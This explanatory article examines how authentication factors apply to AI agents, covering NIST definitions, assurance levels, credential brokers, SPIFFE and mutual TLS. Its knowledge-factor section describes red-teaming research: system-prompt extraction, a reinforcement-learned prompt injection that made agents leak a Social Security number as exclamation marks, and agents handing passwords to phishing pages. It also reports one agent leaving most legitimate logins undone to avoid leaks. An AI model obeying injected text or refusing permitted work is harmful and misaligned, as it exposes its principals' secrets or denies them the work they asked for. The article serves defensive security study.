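# Authentication factors for AI agents and their human operators

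## What authentication factors are, and what an AI agent is

Authentication checks that a party controls the credentials bound to the identity it claims. Security engineers sort the proofs a party can offer into three kinds, called authentication factors: something you know (such as a password), something you have (such as a security key) and something you are (such as a fingerprint).

For most of the history of computing, the party authenticating itself was a person or a program that did one fixed job for a person. AI agents fit neither description well. An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, together with its instructions, memory, tools and surrounding software. It can take actions such as searching a database, sending a message, placing an order or starting another agent. The operators of every system it accesses have to decide whether to let it in, and most of the vocabulary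 they have for that decision comes from work on authenticating people.

### Identification, authentication, authorization

Suppose Ana, a purchasing manager at a pump manufacturer, logs in to the company's ordering system. She first types a username. This step is identification, which tells the system who she claims to be but doesn't prove it. She then enters a password and touches a security key, and the system checks both, which is authentication. The system lets her spend up to $10,000 without a second signature, a limit set through authorization, the decision about what an authenticated party may do.

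Getting the second step right does not ensure the third. Even a perfect identity check would leave several risks, according to the National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines on Evaluation of Techniques for Automated Personal Identification* (1977), an early US government guide. Someone may coerce or bribe an authorized user, or an authorized user may do something unauthorized, for gain or through carelessness. Much of the worry about AI agents concerns that last case, an agent with valid credentials doing the wrong thing, which no authentication factor prevents.

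The standard terms for the parties come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Bureau's successor. In NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity, Ana is the claimant, the party whose identity is in question, and the verifier is the party that checks her claim. Anything she uses to prove her claim, such as a password or a cryptographic device, is an authenticator. The relying party is the service that acts on the result. The same company is often both verifier and relying party.

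A successful login shows only that the claimant controls an authenticator that someone earlier bound to Ana's account. Concluding that the claimant is Ana also depends on her enrollment, when her employer looked at her papers and registered the security key to her, and on her having kept the key to herself since.

### The three factors and their history

The current US definition dates from July 2025. Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, NIST's rules for government online services, give the three factors as follows:

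- Something you know, or knowledge. Ana's password is an example.
- Something you have, or possession. Ana has a security key on her keyring, a small device with a cryptographic key inside.
- Something you are, or inherence. Ana's fingerprint belongs here, as do other biometric characteristics.

Temoshok and colleagues hold that an authenticator always contains or consists of a secret. A fingerprint is not secret, since Ana leaves hers on things she touches, so they accept a biometric only alongside a physical authenticator. They reject security questions about a claimant's personal history. They classify a cryptographic key as a possession because it stays in the device, where only the person holding the device can use it. A key is still a number, though, and somebody could in principle know it. The distinction between knowing and having is clear for human claimants because people do not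 memorize such long keys, but it is less clear for a program, which can read a key from a file as easily as it reads a password.

The triad dates back to at least May 1975, when NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, issued guidelines to help federal agencies carry out the Privacy Act of 1974. The guidelines list three bases for establishing a person's identity, usable "singly or in combination": something the person knows, has or is. The wording has hardly changed since, but the examples have. For something the person knows, the Bureau included facts from the person's background, which NIST no longer accepts. For something the person is, it included recognition by a guard, which it considered "frequently the best defense against unauthorized access."

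The National Bureau of Standards' 1977 guide has the same scheme with slightly different verbs and credits it to Charles Beardsley's article "Is Your Computer Insecure" (*IEEE Spectrum*, January 1972). The scheme appears again in the Bureau's *Guideline on User Authentication Techniques for Computer Network Access Control* (1980), which NIST did not withdraw until February 2005.

*Controlled Accessibility Workshop Report* (Branstad, Browne and colleagues, 1974) had a wider scope. It describes how a working group of twelve drew up a matrix of everything in a computer system that might have to identify itself to something else. The six kinds were people, terminals, computers, programs, operating systems and data. Each could be a claimant or a verifier, which made thirty-six pairs, and the group judged seventeen of them worth discussing, including one program identifying itself to another. For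 people, the group used "something that he has" and information "that only he knows". The Bureau's guidelines of 1975 and 1977 also applied the triad to people, and it became standard in that form.

### Two factors, three levels

Multi-factor authentication requires proofs from at least two different factors. A PIN and a password count as one factor because Ana knows both. A password and a security key count as two, as does a security key that unlocks only with her fingerprint, even though she carries only one object.

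Part of the case for combining methods is arithmetic, which the Bureau worked through in 1977. One method might wrongly accept 8 percent of impostors and wrongly reject 5 percent of legitimate users, while a second has error rates of 12 and 7 percent. If the system requires both, it admits an impostor with probability 0.08 × 0.12 = 0.0096, or just under 1 percent. But legitimate users then fail at least one test with probability 0.05 + 0.07 − (0.05 × 0.07) = 0.1165, or about 12 percent. If either method suffices, the system rejects only 0.35 percent of legitimate users but admits 19 percent of impostors.

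The multiplication works only if the two methods fail independently, an assumption the Bureau stated. Someone who steals a wallet containing both a bank card and a slip of paper with the PIN has overcome only one obstacle, even if the bank's records show two.

NIST grades logins on three authentication assurance levels (AALs). Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), in the authentication volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines*, set these conditions:

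| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the claimant controls the authenticator | Basic | High | Very high |
| Factors | One | Two different | Two different, one of them a cryptographic key |
| Phishing resistance | Not required | Recommended; service must offer it | Required |
| Replay resistance | Not required | Required | Required |
| Authentication intent | Not required | Recommended | Required |
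| Key may leave its device | Yes | Yes | No |
| Longest session before a new login | 30 days | 24 hours | 12 hours |

Phishing resistance means that a fake website cannot collect anything that works on the real one. Replay resistance means that a recording of an old login cannot be used to log in again. Authentication intent requires the claimant to do something, such as press a button, so that malware on Ana's laptop cannot secretly use a security key she has left plugged in. Federal agencies must use at least AAL2 wherever they make personal information available online. AAL3 bans exporting keys, which rules out credentials that sync between a person's phone and laptop.

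Two of the AAL3 conditions look awkward for software. NIST forbids exportable keys because a key that can leave its device can also be copied, and software copies data easily. The other condition is authentication intent, which NIST defines as involving intervention by a user. All three levels address the theft of credentials, but not a subscriber who willingly hands them over.

### One login with a key pair

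A login at AAL3 uses public-key cryptography, typically in the form of a challenge-response protocol. Ana's device holds a private key. The matching public key is no secret, and anyone who has it can check signatures made with the private one. At enrollment her company stored the public key next to her account. A login then goes like this:

1. Ana enters her username.
2. The verifier generates a fresh random number *r*, the challenge, and sends it to her device.
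3. Ana touches the device, which computes a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *r*) and sends back *s*.
4. The verifier runs Check(public key, *r*, *s*). The check succeeds only if someone with the private key signed this particular *r*.
5. The verifier reports the success to the relying party, which opens a session.

The private key never leaves the device. An eavesdropper who records *r* and *s* cannot reuse them, because each login uses a new *r*. A thief who copies the company's database gets public keys, which cannot be used to log in. The new *r* is necessary because a digital signature alone does not protect against replay, as NIST notes in defining the term. If Ana's device signed the same message every time, an eavesdropper could use one recorded signature to log in as her indefinitely. Security keys for the web also sign the name of the site Ana is visiting, so the real site rejects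 a signature obtained by a fake one.

When Ana logs in with a password, she sends the secret itself. Anyone who intercepts it, or tricks her into typing it on a fake page, can later log in as her.

After Ana logs in, the service gives her browser a token, a string of characters that stands for the successful login. The browser attaches the token to each request instead of repeating the login exchange. If the token isn't tied to a key, it is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. An expiry date only shortens the time in which a thief can use a stolen bearer token. With proof of possession, the service binds the token to a public key, and the sender has to produce a fresh signature with the matching private key, so a stolen token is useless without that private key. Ana doesn't see the difference between the two kinds of token, but it is central for agents because they tend to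 reach services through tokens and API keys (long-lived strings that programs present to a service) and seldom through a login page.

### People only?

Only the touch in the five steps depends on Ana being human, since a program can hold a private key and sign *r*. The text of NIST's guidelines, however, suggests that they cover only people. In the main volume, Temoshok and colleagues define a subject as a person and restrict "person" to natural persons. They list machine-to-machine authentication among the topics that the guidelines "do not explicitly address." The same list includes access on behalf of subjects to application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which programs use a service. An agent that orders parts for Ana through a supplier's API falls under both topics.

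*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST concept paper, proposes a project on applying existing identity standards to agents and lists the *Digital Identity Guidelines* among the documents the project would draw on. The paper has separate questions on identification, authentication and authorization. Under authentication, NIST asked the public what would constitute strong authentication for an AI agent, and it took comments until April 2, 2026. By then, NIST had already specified authentication for people at AAL3 in detail, including a recommendation that sessions end after fifteen minutes of inactivity.

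### What an agent consists of

Booth and colleagues describe an agentic system as one that takes in instructions, fetches further context based on them, processes the results, may take some action and returns a response. It can repeat this cycle many times for a single task. Their project excludes language models that answer from their training data alone and those that merely retrieve documents before answering.

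An AI agent is built around a model, which is a very large file of numbers, called weights, fixed by training. The developer adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that make a general model into, say, a purchasing assistant. Many agents also have a memory, which consists of notes that carry over from one session to the next, and tools, which are functions the model can call, such as "search the stock database". Ordinary software connects these parts. It passes text to the model, reads the reply, executes any tool call and feeds the result back in.

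The model only produces output. When an agent "logs in," the surrounding software sends the request, so a developer can either keep the credential in that software or include it in the text that the model reads.

### Four things a credential may name

When an agent sends a credential to a supplier's server, it is not obvious what the credential identifies. In *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and research, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish four possibilities and warn that conflating them leads to mismatched solutions.

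A credential might identify the model, meaning its weights, architecture and training history. A hash of the weights, which is a short value computed from the whole file, can serve as an identifier until someone retrains the model. But if Ana's company and its supplier run their agents on the same commercial model, the hash can't distinguish between the two agents. Developers also publish model cards, which describe a model's training and intended use, but a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that a deployed model is the one it describes.

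It might also refer to the configured agent, meaning a model with a particular system prompt, persona and set of tools. Ana means this when she says "the purchasing agent." Every part of it can change. Otsuka and colleagues find most identity-related vulnerabilities at this level, since an attacker can insert text into the prompt, steal a credential or abuse a tool without altering the model.

The third candidate is the running instance, also called the workload, which is a single process running on a particular machine at a particular time. One configuration may run as thousands of instances at once. An instance typically gets a short-lived certificate or token under SPIFFE, an open framework for giving identities to running software, after the issuer checks properties of the requesting process. Such a credential authenticates "the container and not the content," as Otsuka and colleagues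 put it. The supplier learns which process is connecting, but not what that process will do next.

Finally, a credential may carry authority delegated by a principal, the person or organization for whom the agent acts. The credential is usually an access token under OAuth, the common standard for letting a program act within a user's account without the user's password. Each time an agent passes authority on, the set of permitted actions should narrow. Otsuka and colleagues concede that delegated authority differs somewhat in kind from the other three, since a model, an agent or an instance can each carry it.

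The four can change independently. A vendor may replace the model while the system prompt stays the same. Restarting a server creates a new instance with the same configuration. If Ana goes on leave and her employer withdraws the grant, the agent keeps running but has no permission to act. For Ana herself, the equivalents stay together because she is the person her employer enrolled, the person at the keyboard and the person who answers for the order. Few companies make these distinctions in practice. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure showing that only 21.9 percent of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right.

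Otsuka and colleagues conclude from these differences that engineers cannot build identity infrastructure for agents by extending the human kind and must design it from first principles. They say passwords, biometrics and single sign-on have already "collapsed" under the load. Taken literally, that would mean an agent can satisfy none of the three factors. Booth and colleagues instead favor existing standards. The ratings in Otsuka and colleagues' own survey fit their strong conclusion poorly. They judge SPIFFE-style workload authentication ready for production and call authentication the most mature function they examined, with the worst gaps in delegation and governance. Challenge-response also carries over to software unchanged. The assumption that a key stands for one particular party is much harder to carry over, and the case for a new design is strongest there.

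### Ana's order

Ana tells her company's orchestrating agent, which divides a job and assigns the pieces to other agents, to buy 400 shaft seals for under $6,000. The orchestrating agent checks the stock and starts a sub-agent to deal with a supplier. The supplier has an agent of its own, which quotes prices and takes orders. Someone or something has to prove an identity at each of these points:

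1. Ana logs in to her company's system.
2. The orchestrating agent receives an instruction, and its software has to establish that the instruction comes from Ana and not from a colleague, or from a sentence in an email that the agent has just read.
3. The orchestrating agent queries the stock database, whose operator needs to know which agent is calling and for whom.
4. The new sub-agent asks for credentials, and has to show that it is the process that the orchestrating agent started.
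5. The orchestrating agent sends the sub-agent its task, and the sub-agent needs a way to tell that message from anyone else's.
6. The sub-agent contacts the supplier's agent and has to prove that it represents Ana's company and may commit the company's money.
7. The supplier's agent has to prove that it belongs to the supplier. Otherwise the sub-agent may send the order and the payment details to an impostor.
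8. The quote comes to $6,400, over the limit, so the orchestrating agent asks Ana for approval. She needs to know that the request comes from her own company's agent.
9. Ana approves, and the company needs proof that the approval is hers and that she meant to give it for this amount.

NIST's 2025 guidelines address the kind of proof that Ana gives at the first and last points. At the second, an already open session usually takes the place of new proof from her. At the other six, the claimant is software. The project that Booth and colleagues propose would cover the exchanges inside Ana's company, but for now it excludes external agents from untrusted sources. The two companies' agents are external and untrusted to each other until they have authenticated each other.

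## Knowledge: can an agent keep a secret?

A knowledge factor is a secret that the claimant can produce and other parties cannot. Ana's password qualifies, even if she hasn't memorized it, as long as she can type it in and nobody else has learned it. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* classifies a password as "something you know" even if the subscriber has written it down, but a printed card of one-time codes as "something you have." So an agent that reads its password from a file can still have a knowledge factor. The harder part for an agent is keeping everyone else from learning the secret.

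An agent's usual secret is an API key, which its software sends with each request, much as Ana sends her password. NIST's *Back to the Future* argues that static API keys "do not prove identity", because any person or program with the key can call the service. Often, several parties share a key by design. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6 percent of organizations run agents on shared API keys.

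### Five places to put it

A developer can put an agent's secret in five places, each open to different readers:

| Place | Who can read it there | A typical way out |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone who has the model file | The model repeats something it memorized in training |
| System prompt | The developer and the company hosting the model | Someone persuades the model to recite its instructions |
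| Memory | Whoever runs the memory store | The software loads an old note into a new conversation |
| Files | Any program running under the same user account | A tool opens the file, or a developer publishes it |
| Environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts) | The agent's process and the programs it launches | A program prints its settings during debugging |

A model's weights are the worst place to keep an agent's secret, because all agents built on that model would share it and the developer could replace it only by changing the weights. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier research showing that models can reproduce secrets they memorized from their training data.

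A system prompt is easier to change but not much more private. *Just Ask* (2026) reports extracting system prompts from all 41 models tested. Its consistency scores compare extractions with one another, and two extractions can agree without matching the real prompt. Even so, a developer would be unwise to put a key in a system prompt.

Secrets often reach an agent's memory by accident. Suppose Ana pastes a supplier's API key into the chat because the agent asked for it. According to Kenney and colleagues, the key can then end up in the conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, error messages and code that the agent writes. Deleting her message doesn't remove the other copies.

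Files and environment variables stay out of a model's input until a program puts them there. Skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people download to give an agent new abilities, often do this. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace, searched them for credential handling and ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake credentials. They confirmed problems in 520 skills, 83 of them malicious and the rest careless. The careless skills had 1,371 flaws, and in 1,007 of these a program printed a credential, usually for debugging. An ordinary program's printed output goes to a developer's screen or a log, but agent frameworks feed it back to the model, and anyone talking to the agent can then ask for the credential.

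### The argument that agents have no knowledge factor

The case against agents runs as follows:

1. To produce a secret, an agent must have it in its context window, the text that the model reads before it writes anything.
2. Text in the context window can reach the output.
3. Hostile input can steer the output.
4. Outsiders can therefore get at the secret, so it is not reliably exclusive to the agent.

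Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that a model can leak a secret from its context even while following an instruction not to reveal it. They gave eight commercial models a random number to protect and asked for it outright 160 times, and no model revealed it. They then gave the models harmless tasks, such as writing a list of random numbers, and trained decoders to guess the secret from the answers. For each model and each length of secret, they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten responses per prompt, setting aside a tenth of the data for testing.

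The best decoders recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, they recovered 82 percent of secrets from Claude and 44 percent from Gemini, while blind guessing would succeed once in 10,000 tries. With eight digits, the best result was 41 percent of individual digits recovered, compared with 10 percent by chance. Decoders never beat chance on Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5.4 nano when secrets had four or more digits. All of these figures assume the attacker picks the most revealing prompt.

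The likely cause is that models avoid the number they were told to keep secret. If the secret is 47 and someone asks the model for hundreds of two-digit numbers, 47 turns up less often than it should. Fairoze and colleagues call this suppression. Across the eight models, suppression correlated strongly with leakage, though mainly because the leaky models all suppressed and the resistant ones barely did. Stricter instructions made the secret easier to find on Claude Opus 4.6. The decoder did no better than chance when a terse instruction told the model to keep the number private, but it recovered 64 percent of digits when the instruction was long and emphatic.

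This leak probably matters more for PINs than for API keys. The attacker has to know the secret's length, and the prompt has to single out the value to protect. Open-ended prompts also leaked almost nothing. A random 40-character key would never appear in a list by chance, so a model that avoids it leaves no visible gap. But the models seem to avoid more than the exact number, since a decoder recovered the leading digit of eight-digit secrets every time from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is still unknown whether long keys are safe from this method, because Fairoze and colleagues reconstructed only numbers. In a separate test they inferred whether a particular personal fact, such as a health condition, was in the context, but they did not recover the wording of any text.

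Attackers who can feed an agent hostile input can do much more than wait for a statistical gap. In another experiment, Fairoze and colleagues put a nine-digit US Social Security number into the files of a personal assistant agent and attacked it by prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow someone other than its principal. They used reinforcement learning to refine a message until the agent expressed the first digit as a number of exclamation marks. A second message asked for the other eight digits in the same form. The attack recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials on Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while 350 direct requests to each model yielded nothing. A filter that searches outgoing text for the number would have missed every leak from Gemini but caught Claude, which also spelled the number out in 69 of its 70 trials.

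An attacker may not need any such trick, because an agent has to send its password to log in, and a fake login page can collect it. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with login details for 15 invented online services. In 512 scenarios, the user asked the agent to sign in at a particular link, and half of the links were deceptive. Over three runs, agents submitted account information to deceptive pages at rates ranging from 19.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small and older model.

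Those rates include cases where an agent logs in to the correct site over an unencrypted connection, which Ahmed and colleagues also count as a leak. This exposes the password to eavesdroppers but doesn't give it to an impostor. Claude Opus 4.8 made this mistake in 90.6 percent of the relevant cases, which would account for roughly a third of all its leaks in this test.

In another 256 scenarios, the user only asked the agent to sort an inbox. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in just 1.8 percent of the phishing runs, but it also left 88.3 percent of the legitimate requests undone. An agent can avoid leaking its password by never logging in, but then it can't do tasks that require a login. Giving the agent the service's official domain and telling it to compare domains worked better. In the login scenarios, this cut GPT-5-mini's leak rate from 71.9 to 22.4 percent, and the model also completed more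 of the genuine logins.

Text in an agent's context can reach its output, and hostile input can steer that output, with success rates that vary widely by model and attack. This doesn't rule out a knowledge factor for agents. People also fall for fake login pages, so if a secret had to be reliably known only to its holder, Ana's password wouldn't count either. NIST states that passwords are not phishing-resistant but still accepts them as a factor.

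The experiments support a weaker claim, that a secret in an agent's context is a poor knowledge factor, and in some ways worse than a secret Ana knows. Her agent reads strangers' emails and web pages as part of its job. An attacker who has worked out how to read one model's outputs can reuse the method on every agent built on that model, whereas a thief who deceives Ana learns little about deceiving her colleagues. The agent's one advantage is that it can use a different long random key for every service, which rules out guessing and limits the damage when one key leaks.

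### How many keys leak

Most of the available counts come from GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding leaked credentials. It detected 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34 percent more than the year before. It attributes 1,275,105 of the leaked secrets it counted to AI services, up 81 percent. Many of these are keys that people use to reach a model, so the figure doesn't show how many agents' own credentials leaked.

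Configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, often contain the keys for those tools. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked (The Hacker News, 2026). The other 91 percent may have expired, or GitGuardian may have been unable to test them.

Leaked keys also stay useful for a long time. When GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64 percent still worked in January 2026. Deleting a key from the code does little if its owner doesn't also cancel it. Chen and colleagues found that credentials developers had removed from the original skills remained in more than 50 independent copies.

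### Moltbook

A verifier can also leak an agent's secret, however careful the agent is. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became popular in early 2026, and its founder said that AI had written all of its code. Researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code it sent to every browser. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that such a key is harmless if the database has rules about who may read which rows. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the key could read and change the whole database.

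The database contained 1.5 million API tokens, which an attacker could have used to post as any agent on the site. It also held 4,060 private conversations between agents. In some of them, the agents had shared credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys in plain text. Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of January 31, 2026 (UTC), and the last fix was in place a little over three hours later.

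Moltbook kept its agents' tokens in readable form. NIST requires verifiers to store people's passwords only as salted hashes, scrambled values from which nobody can directly recover the passwords. A service can store agents' tokens the same way, so that a thief who copies the hashes can't use them to log in. Hashing would not have protected the OpenAI keys, because those were in messages.

Agents may also have exposed API keys in their public posts. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched Moltbook's posts and comments for text in the format of an API key and found 572 matches from 101 agents. The search checked only the format, so some matches may be examples or made-up keys.

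### Keeping the secret away from the model

The main reply to the argument against agents is that the secret doesn't have to be in the context window. Software outside the model, called a vault, broker or proxy, can hold the secret and add it to a request at the last moment. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) calls this approach credential separation.

Suppose Ana's sub-agent needs a price for the shaft seals and the supplier's server accepts an API key. With a broker, the call goes like this:

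1. Before the job starts, an administrator stores the supplier's key in the broker under the name "seal-supplier", together with the only web address to which the broker may send it.
2. The model in the sub-agent writes a tool call that names "seal-supplier" and asks for a quote on 400 shaft seals.
3. The sub-agent's software passes the call to the broker, a separate process.
4. The broker checks that this sub-agent may use "seal-supplier" and that the request is going to the stored address.
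5. The broker adds the key and sends the request over an encrypted connection.
6. The supplier's server checks the key and returns a quote.
7. The broker passes the quote back, and the model reads "$6,400".

The model never reads the key, so no prompt can make the model reveal it. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a system of this kind for healthcare. The team audited its own agents and found credentials scattered through startup scripts, workspace files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. It then moved all of them into a proxy beside each agent, which also limits how often the agent can call, which services it can reach and how much data it can send. According to the paper, an attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but can't obtain the credentials.

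Kenney and colleagues tested a broker on September 27, 2026, by running code where an agent's code would run and looking for the key. They searched the environment variables and a dozen likely file locations, and they called three websites that send back whatever they receive, in case the broker attached the key to those requests too. An authenticated call to GitHub worked, the key turned up nowhere else, and all 16 checks had the expected result. The test was small, though, and the researchers work for the company that makes the broker. They did not try to redirect a request to another site after the broker had added the key. One connection also failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request. The failure did not leak the key, but it left the agent without access.

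A broker gives little protection when an agent asks for the wrong thing. If an email from a stranger convinces the sub-agent to order 4,000 seals, the broker attaches the key to that order just as it would to the right one, unless a rule forbids it. Kenney and colleagues rated threats by their own judgment on a scale up to 25. They rated the danger from secrets pasted into prompts at 25 without a broker and 4 with one, but their rating for connections with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15.

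*SUDP* (2026) proposes a protocol that narrows this gap by having a person sign each operation. The software that holds the secret, called the custodian, performs only the operations the person has signed. If Ana had signed an order for 400 seals, the custodian would refuse one for 4,000.

### Knowledge, or control of a process?

The supplier's server still receives a secret string and checks it, but the broker now holds that string. The sub-agent contributes a name, "seal-supplier", which isn't secret, and a request from a process whose requests the broker accepts. Whoever controls that process can get the broker to use the string, and the model doesn't need access to any secret.

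Ana may also log in with a password she has never looked at, if her password manager fills in a random one. NIST requires verifiers to allow password managers and autofill, and it still classifies the password as something she knows. But Ana can open her password manager and read the password, while the sub-agent cannot read the credential its broker holds. She also has to unlock the manager first, perhaps with a password she remembers.

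The sub-agent needs some way to unlock the broker. If it uses another password in the context window, an attacker can target that password in the same ways as before. If it uses a signing key or evidence about the running process, it no longer relies on knowledge. A broker therefore protects the secret well, but only because the agent no longer knows it. The agent must instead prove that it controls a process.

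### Tests of what an agent can do

"Something you know" could also mean knowing how to do something. Several developers have built tests of this kind, usually called reverse CAPTCHAs. An ordinary CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to admit people and keep programs out, and a reverse CAPTCHA does the opposite. A site like Moltbook might want one, because Wiz found that Moltbook had no way to tell an AI agent from a person with a script.

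*BOTCHA* gives the caller 50 math problems and one second to solve them. Browser Use, a company whose software lets agents operate web browsers, tried a wordier puzzle for signing up new agents. Secilmis's *Prove You Are a Robot* includes an example about a bird flying between two trains. The text is full of random capitals and symbols, and its numbers are spelled out in Toki Pona, an invented language, so a language model can read it easily but a person would give up.

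Many such tests don't even show that the caller is an AI agent. *aCAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines five earlier systems and argues that a short conventional script can pass most of their challenges, which include computing hashes and listing prime numbers. The paper's own test requires the caller to read instructions in ordinary language, visit a series of web addresses in the right order and use what it learned at earlier steps. This takes reasoning that a simple script lacks, and the caller must finish faster than a person could.

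Even a perfect version of the test would not show the supplier whose agent is calling. If a million agents can pass, passing identifies none of them, just as knowing a password shared by a million people identifies no one. Making the test harder shrinks the group, but agents running the same model with similar tools will still tend to pass or fail together. A thief can also have their own agent take the test, and it will pass because it is a real agent. On Moltbook, a good test might have stopped people from posting by hand as fake agents, but it would not have stopped about 17,000 owners from registering 1.5 million agents, or shown which owner an agent belonged to. Xu and colleagues accept this limit and propose their test as an addition to identity protocols.

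Browser Use retired its puzzle in August 2026. Secilmis now advises most users to create an API key and hand it to their agent.

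## Possession: keys and tokens that an agent holds

Ana's security key works as proof because nobody else can use it while it is on her keyring, and because she would notice if it were stolen. She would find it missing the next time she logged in and could have her company cancel it. Exclusive control and noticeable loss are the two marks of a possession factor, and a physical object usually has both.

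Almost everything an agent holds is stored as data, such as a key in a file. Someone who copies the file leaves the original in place, and the agent goes on working as before. Temoshok and colleagues list theft and duplication as separate threats, and they note that duplication can happen "with or without" the subscriber's knowledge. One of their examples is a copied private key.

### Is a software key only a long secret?

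A program can read a private key from a file as easily as an API key, so one could argue that an agent doesn't possess anything, and that calling the private key "something you have" and the API key "something you know" is just a choice of label. NIST's guidelines accept a software key as something the claimant has, but their warning that an attacker who gets into the owner's computer may copy the key lends the argument some support.

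The reply is that the two behave differently in use. An impostor that the agent mistakes for the service receives its API key, but only a signature made with its private key. If Moltbook's agents had logged in with key pairs, the exposed database would have held public keys instead of tokens. (Visitors could also change that database, so an attacker might still have replaced an agent's public key with their own.)

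Signing does not protect a stored key, though. The carelessly written skills that Chen and colleagues found printing credentials could print a private key just as easily, and anyone who read the output could then sign as the agent. The skeptic is right that a key in a file the agent's tools can open is a secret, although it can leak in fewer ways than an API key. A key becomes more like a possession as it gets harder for anything, including the agent's own software, to read it rather than just use it.

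### A file, a key store and a hardware module

Any program running under the same user account as the agent can usually read its key file. Backups and copies of the machine's disk image also contain the key.

An operating system's key store, such as the keychain on a Mac, encrypts keys and restricts which programs may use them. Temoshok and colleagues recommend this kind of storage for keys that don't need hardware protection, and they require access controls that limit each key to the software components that need it. A key store protects against a stray script or a stolen disk. It offers less protection against a malicious skill, because the agent's software is an approved program and the skill may run inside it.

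A hardware module signs messages with a key but has no command for returning the key. Examples are the security key on Ana's keyring, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in many laptops and servers, and a trusted execution environment, which is a protected part of a processor. Temoshok and colleagues treat a key as exportable unless protected hardware generates, stores and uses it where software can't reach it, and the main processor can't reprogram that hardware to release it. Keys in files and ordinary key stores are therefore exportable, and NIST doesn't allow them at AAL3.

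The hardware module makes the agent's key a possession in most of the ways that Ana's is, since only one device holds the key and a thief would have to steal that device. But the key belongs to the machine, and the agent only has permission to use it. Temoshok and colleagues describe malicious code that logs in remote attackers by using an authenticator connected to a computer. Ana's security key blocks this by requiring her touch. Her sub-agent may place an order at three in the morning, when nobody is there to touch a key, so its module has to sign whenever approved software requests a signature.

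Hardware keys are also awkward for agents that move between machines. If a cloud provider restarts a sub-agent on another machine, the key stays in the old one. Many companies therefore give each process a new key when it starts and replace the key often.

### How a process gets its first key

A new process needs some way to show that it deserves a key, and a password stored in a file would only bring back the old problem. SPIRE, a widely used implementation of the SPIFFE framework, relies on evidence from the surrounding machine instead. It has a central server and a helper program on every machine. (SPIFFE's name for the helper is "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.) The credential it issues is usually a certificate, a signed document that links a public key to a name. As SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the process, Ana's sub-agent would get its certificate as follows:

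1. An administrator registers the name "purchasing/sub-agent" with the server, together with the properties a process must have to receive it. It might have to run under the user account "purchasing" on one of the company's purchasing machines.
2. The node check comes first. When the machine starts, the helper obtains a document from the cloud provider that identifies the machine, and sends it to the server. The server asks the provider whether the document is valid, and if so issues the helper a certificate of its own.
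3. The helper connects with that certificate. The server sends it only the registrations that apply to its machine, then signs a certificate for each one. The helper keeps these in memory.
4. The process check begins when the sub-agent starts and asks the helper for an identity over a local connection. The sub-agent presents no password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, which user account it runs under and where its program file is.
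5. The helper compares the answers with the registered properties. If they match, it gives the sub-agent the certificate and the matching private key.
6. Before the certificate expires, the system replaces it without restarting the sub-agent, a step that Palo Alto Networks describes in its account of SPIFFE.

The sub-agent never needs a stored password, because the cloud provider verifies the machine's identity and the operating system that of the process. Where no cloud provider can identify a machine, the helper can use a key in the machine's TPM or a join token from an administrator, which is a shared secret that expires after one use.

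The process check is only as strict as the registered properties. If the administrator registers only the account "purchasing", a malicious program running under that account will also get the sub-agent's certificate. The server does not perform this check itself and relies on the helper's result. An attacker who controls the whole machine can therefore obtain the certificate of every process registered there, but not those of processes registered only on other machines. Two copies of the sub-agent with the same properties also get the same name. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce that a running agent is unique without tying it to hardware.

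In the ordinary setup, step 5 delivers the private key as data, so malware inside the sub-agent can copy it. SPIRE limits the damage by issuing certificates that expire quickly. If they last an hour, a thief can use a stolen key for at most an hour, and can't get another without a process that passes the check.

### Mutual TLS

With a certificate and a key, the sub-agent can prove itself to the supplier. One way is mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections, and normally only the server proves its identity. In the mutual form, both sides do:

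1. The sub-agent's software and the supplier's server exchange fresh random values and agree on encryption keys.
2. The server sends its certificate and signs the messages exchanged so far.
3. The sub-agent's software sends its own certificate and signs the messages exchanged so far.
4. Each side checks the other's signature and whether it trusts the issuer of the other's certificate.

The signed messages are unique to this connection. If an impostor forwards the sub-agent's signature to the real supplier, the signature fails because the impostor's connection to the supplier has different random values. Temoshok and colleagues say this holds even if the impostor has obtained a certificate in the supplier's name.

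The service that issues the sub-agent's access token can also write a hash of the sub-agent's certificate into the token. The supplier then accepts the token only over a connection opened with that certificate. A thief who has copied only the token cannot open such a connection, because step 3 requires the private key.

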